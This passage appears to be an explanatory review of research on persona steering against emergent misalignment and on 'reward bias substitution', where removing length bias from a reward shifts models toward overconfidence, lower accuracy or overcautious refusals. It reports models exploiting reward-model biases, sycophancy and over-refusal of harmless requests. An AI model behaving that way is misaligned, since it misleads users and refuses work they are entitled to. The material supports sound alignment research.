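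In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the persona during training. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 51%, whereas steering with a random vector lowered it. Explaining away predicts the increase, because the weights had to supply more of the persona to offset the steering. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that developers who push a model away from bad behaviour during training may teach it more of that behaviour.

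Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, recommended steering towards the trait, partly because this preserved general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this recommendation on two Qwen models and a Llama model. They fine-tuned each model on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering at various strengths. Without steering, trait scores were 89% to 100%. The strongest steering reduced sycophancy to 28% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% on the Qwen models. Hallucination remained at 70% or more on all three.

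Steering hardly changed scores on a standard knowledge test, but it did change how often the models refused harmful requests. With the hallucination data, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model. Most of this drop probably came from undoing the damage of fine-tuning on that data, which had badly weakened refusals. With the sycophancy data, the changes were smaller, and in every model their direction differed between at least two of the three safety benchmarks. On Llama, for example, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one benchmark and slightly less often on another. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a vector for hallucination can affect refusals more than it affects hallucination.

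*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports an unexpected benefit of stronger persona steering during training. Accuracy on a question-answering task rose from 42.5% at the weakest setting to 48.9% at the strongest, over five runs each. The researchers could not fully explain the gain, but they suggest that the vector may have prevented overfitting. If so, some of the benefit of steering could come from disturbing the training in general rather than from accounting for a particular trait. Steering with a random vector of the same size, as Drake and Eberstadt did, would help to separate the two effects.

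## When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one unwanted feature from a reward can make another more common in the trained model, an effect they call reward bias substitution. For this reason, they consider it insufficient to judge a repair only by its effect on the feature it targets, as developers usually do. Their main example is response length, which many published repairs target.

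### Subtracting a feature from the reward

To measure how much a reward depends on length, the researchers write it as a weighted sum of named features:

r = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + remainder

Here f₁ might be a response's length and f₂ the confidence it expresses. The weights are those that make the remainder as small as possible, in the least-squares sense, over a chosen set of responses:

g = E[f fᵀ]⁻¹ · E[f r]

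where f is the column of feature values and E is an average over the responses. The weight gᵢ is the reward's linear reliance on feature i. The repair subtracts that feature's share:

r′ = r − gᵢfᵢ

This is reward shaping with λ set to the measured reliance. On the responses used for that measurement, r′ has zero reliance on feature i, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. A developer who checks the repair on those responses will therefore always find that it worked.

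The policy trained on r′ writes different responses from those used to check the repair, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. The reliance measured on the new responses may not be zero. In one finding they cite, a reward model's score rises with length up to about 100 tokens and then levels off. A weight estimated on short answers would be too large for long ones, and subtracting it would penalize length where the reward model had hardly favoured it.

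### An example with two features

Confidence can rise even if the reward is a linear function of the features with fixed weights. Suppose that, in the starting model's responses to a single prompt, length and confidence each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers tend to hedge more. The reward is 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1.

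The best policy multiplies the starting distribution by exp(r/β). Let y hold the two feature values, c the two weights and Σ the covariance matrix. Completing the square in the exponent gives

−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy/β = −½ (y − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − Σc/β) + constant

This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by Σc/β. With both terms in the reward, the shifts are

length: 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

confidence: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0

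Training makes the answers longer and leaves confidence where it was. After the repair removes the length term, the shifts become

length: −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25

confidence: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Confidence rises by half a standard deviation after the repair, although its weight in the reward never changed. Before the repair, the push towards longer answers also increased hedging, which exactly cancelled the effect of the reward for confidence. Removing the length term in this example therefore reveals an effect that the confidence term already had, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe optimization pressure as moving from one feature to another.

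Subtracting only part of the length term still raises confidence. If developers subtract a fraction t of the term, length shifts by 0.75 − t and confidence by 0.5t. Subtracting three quarters returns length to its starting level but raises confidence by 0.375. Subtracting all of it makes answers shorter than the starting model's.

In general, the repair changes average confidence by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation and a is the weight removed from length. With a correlation of +0.5, the same repair would have reduced the shift in confidence from 1 to 0.5. Positive correlations may be why Bhalla and colleagues saw formatting habits decline together. For small changes, a similar rule holds for any distribution if ρ is replaced by the covariance of the two features in the policy's own answers to a prompt. Developers could estimate that covariance from sampled answers before training, at least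 for features they can measure.

Removing one term can also strengthen the others. In this example, removing the length term reduces the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.87 to 0.5. Many training pipelines rescale rewards to a fixed spread. If the pipeline restored the original spread here, the weight on confidence would rise by 73% and the shift in confidence would be 0.87 instead of 0.5. Ranking tests would not detect this, because they don't detect changes of scale.

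### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the repaired one. They check for changes in true quality, meaning what the developers want, and in the average of any other spurious feature. A spurious feature is one that makes no difference to true quality once the other features are known.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
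|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No apparent effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, removing the targeted feature helps more than the side effect hurts, so the side effect is easy to miss. Overcorrection can happen because developers subtract too much, or because the feature was informative, as length is when a longer answer covers more. Testing several weaker versions of the repair can distinguish these causes. If one of them performs better than the original reward, the full repair subtracted too much.

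The same method can also give different results depending on the data used to estimate the reliance, so a length repair fitted to human preferences may behave differently from one fitted to a language model's preferences.

The right-hand column covers more than the word "substitution" suggests, because it includes decreases in other spurious features. A length repair that also reduced flattery but left quality the same would count as neutral substitution. The taxonomy also uses the unrepaired policy as its baseline, so a repair that only returns a feature to its starting level counts as a change. This would happen in the two-feature example if the reward had no term for confidence, because training on the original reward would lower confidence by 0.5 and the repair would reverse that. Developers therefore need to know the direction of each change and the starting model's level of each feature.

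### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

According to the paper's impossibility theorem, no score computed from the audit data alone can always distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and correlations with length. The theorem holds even if the test includes the true quality of every response.

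The proof constructs four starting models that share the same reward, repair, audit data and β but have different outcomes. There are three features, which can be called length, confidence and accuracy. The reward is their sum, and true quality is accuracy alone. In the audit data, the features are uncorrelated, so each has a reliance of 1 and the repair leaves confidence plus accuracy. The starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. With β = 1, Σc/β gives these results:

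| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

None of these four models produced the audit responses, so the responses don't show the correlations that determine the outcome. Each benchmark score is the same in all four rows. Confidence falls in the third row, but it would rise if its correlation with length had the opposite sign, and the argument would still hold.

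The theorem shows only that a fixed test can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models selected responses, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Fixed tests therefore give useful information about reward models, but they cannot guarantee that a repair worked.

The proof also applies only when the audit data differ from the starting model's own responses. If the responses come from that model and β is known, developers can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate the new policy's averages without training it. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy changes a lot. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few samples can determine the estimate.

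A matching sufficiency theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart if they also examine responses from the policies trained on the original and repaired rewards. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by averages over those responses. The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of text. For example, a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. The classification compares two policies regardless of how they were trained, so it also applies to DPO.

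The hardest requirement is knowing the true quality of the responses. Developers who could measure it directly would have little need for a learned reward. Most have to use a partial measure, such as factual accuracy, and a repair may cause damage that this measure doesn't detect.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted a length penalty:

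r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They used three values of λ, with four 600-step runs for each. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model wrote an answer and stated how likely it was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
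| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must be responsible. A developer who tested only length and MMLU would have concluded that the training had fully succeeded.

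The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase and higher confidence for the other 4. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

The stronger penalty also did more than remove a preference for length, so the experiment is better evidence about forcing a model to be brief than about cancelling a length bias. Ordinary training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training. At λ = 4, answers were already slightly shorter than before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear damage came at λ = 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training.

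Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as harmful substitution because reward models tend to favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. They did not test whether this reward model favoured stated confidence in the new policy's answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. The penalty could have reduced accuracy in some other way, and the small rise in confidence could have been a side effect.

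The researchers cite independent evidence that this reward model has other biases a policy could exploit. In one audit, it rewarded 10 of 17 suspected attributes that a stronger language model rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, although the researchers had reason to expect that it would. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour endorsement. However, the training experiment measured whether the model gave up a correct answer when challenged, not whether it endorsed a user's behaviour.

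### Two repairs on five reward models

The researchers also retested two published methods for removing length bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use a linear probe to estimate a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, then remove that direction. Three of the five researchers behind the probe method also took part in the retest, so the group was partly testing its own work.

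A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to all prompts. But a reward model selects only among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

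The table gives the within-prompt correlations and how often answers chosen with the repaired reward beat answers chosen with the original. A judge picked the winners, and the win rate is statistically controlled for length, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
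| Ai2, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned three preferences for longer answers into preferences for shorter ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favouring longer answers. It also lowered the accuracy of the answers chosen by Ai2's model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

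A correlation near zero, even within prompts, did not guarantee better answers. The probe almost eliminated the correlation in Ai2's model but gave the worst win rate in the table. Calibration left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its win rate rose slightly. These results support testing the chosen answers directly.

In the retest, the researchers measured no feature other than length, so their results do not show substitution. They used the calibration method at a default setting, so the results do not refute the method either. In the original paper's tests, training with DPO on calibrated rewards raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points compared with uncalibrated rewards.

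### The survey of published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that a repair had succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the retest above. Twelve reported better results from the trained or selected responses but did not track enough other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of the policy's responses.

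*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) is one of the twelve. It trains a reward model on extra response pairs designed to separate length from content quality. According to the survey, this raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19.0% to 37.2% and made its answers shorter. The repair may well have been a complete success, but the policy could also have become overconfident without anyone noticing, since none of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's responses.

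Some of the failures look more like overcorrection than substitution. Bu and colleagues tested a method that balances the training data so that longer responses don't win more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points. The trained policy won 25% of comparisons with a policy trained without the balancing and lost 45%, and its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. Substitution may also have occurred here, but nobody measured other features.

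A reward model's score on an easy safety test fell by 44 percentage points after researchers reweighted its training pairs to reduce several biases. They had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model came to favour refusing harmless requests. This shift showed up on a fixed benchmark only because it happened to include such requests.

The survey's standard requires a list of every relevant spurious feature, which no one can provide for ordinary text, so the survey does not show that the 30 repairs failed. Lamparth and colleagues say that even with all the recommended measurements, developers could establish only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

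### Checks for a new repair

The researchers recommend that anyone who proposes a repair should:

- train a policy on the repaired reward, or use the reward to select from sampled answers, and measure the quality of the results with an independent judge;
- measure length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers at a minimum, whichever feature the repair targets;
- report the spread of the reward scores before and after the repair;
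- repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and with a repair fitted to different audit data;
- try partial repairs if quality does not improve.

Most of this is practical for developers who were going to train a policy anyway. Bhalla and colleagues did part of it when they tested their refusal repairs on both harmful and harmless requests and measured general accuracy.

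The minimum list would miss some known side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training and gave overcautious refusals. Length, confidence and sycophancy scores might not have revealed these problems. Automated searches for reward model biases could suggest more features to track, but developers would then have to measure those features in the new policy's answers.

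It is uncertain how common harmful substitution is. The only training experiment in the paper used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a colleague, reports milder effects from penalizing long reasoning while training two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. The models took some shortcuts, but the researchers found nothing too concerning, and on one test the written reasoning became more faithful. Side effects may be milder in mathematics because a reward for correct answers should not favour confident language, which leaves less of that bias for a length penalty to expose.

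The recommended checks also compare averages, which can hide opposite changes. If a repaired model became more confident about medicine and less confident about history, its average confidence might not change. Measuring each feature separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal this. Bhalla and colleagues found flattery in answers about physics this way.
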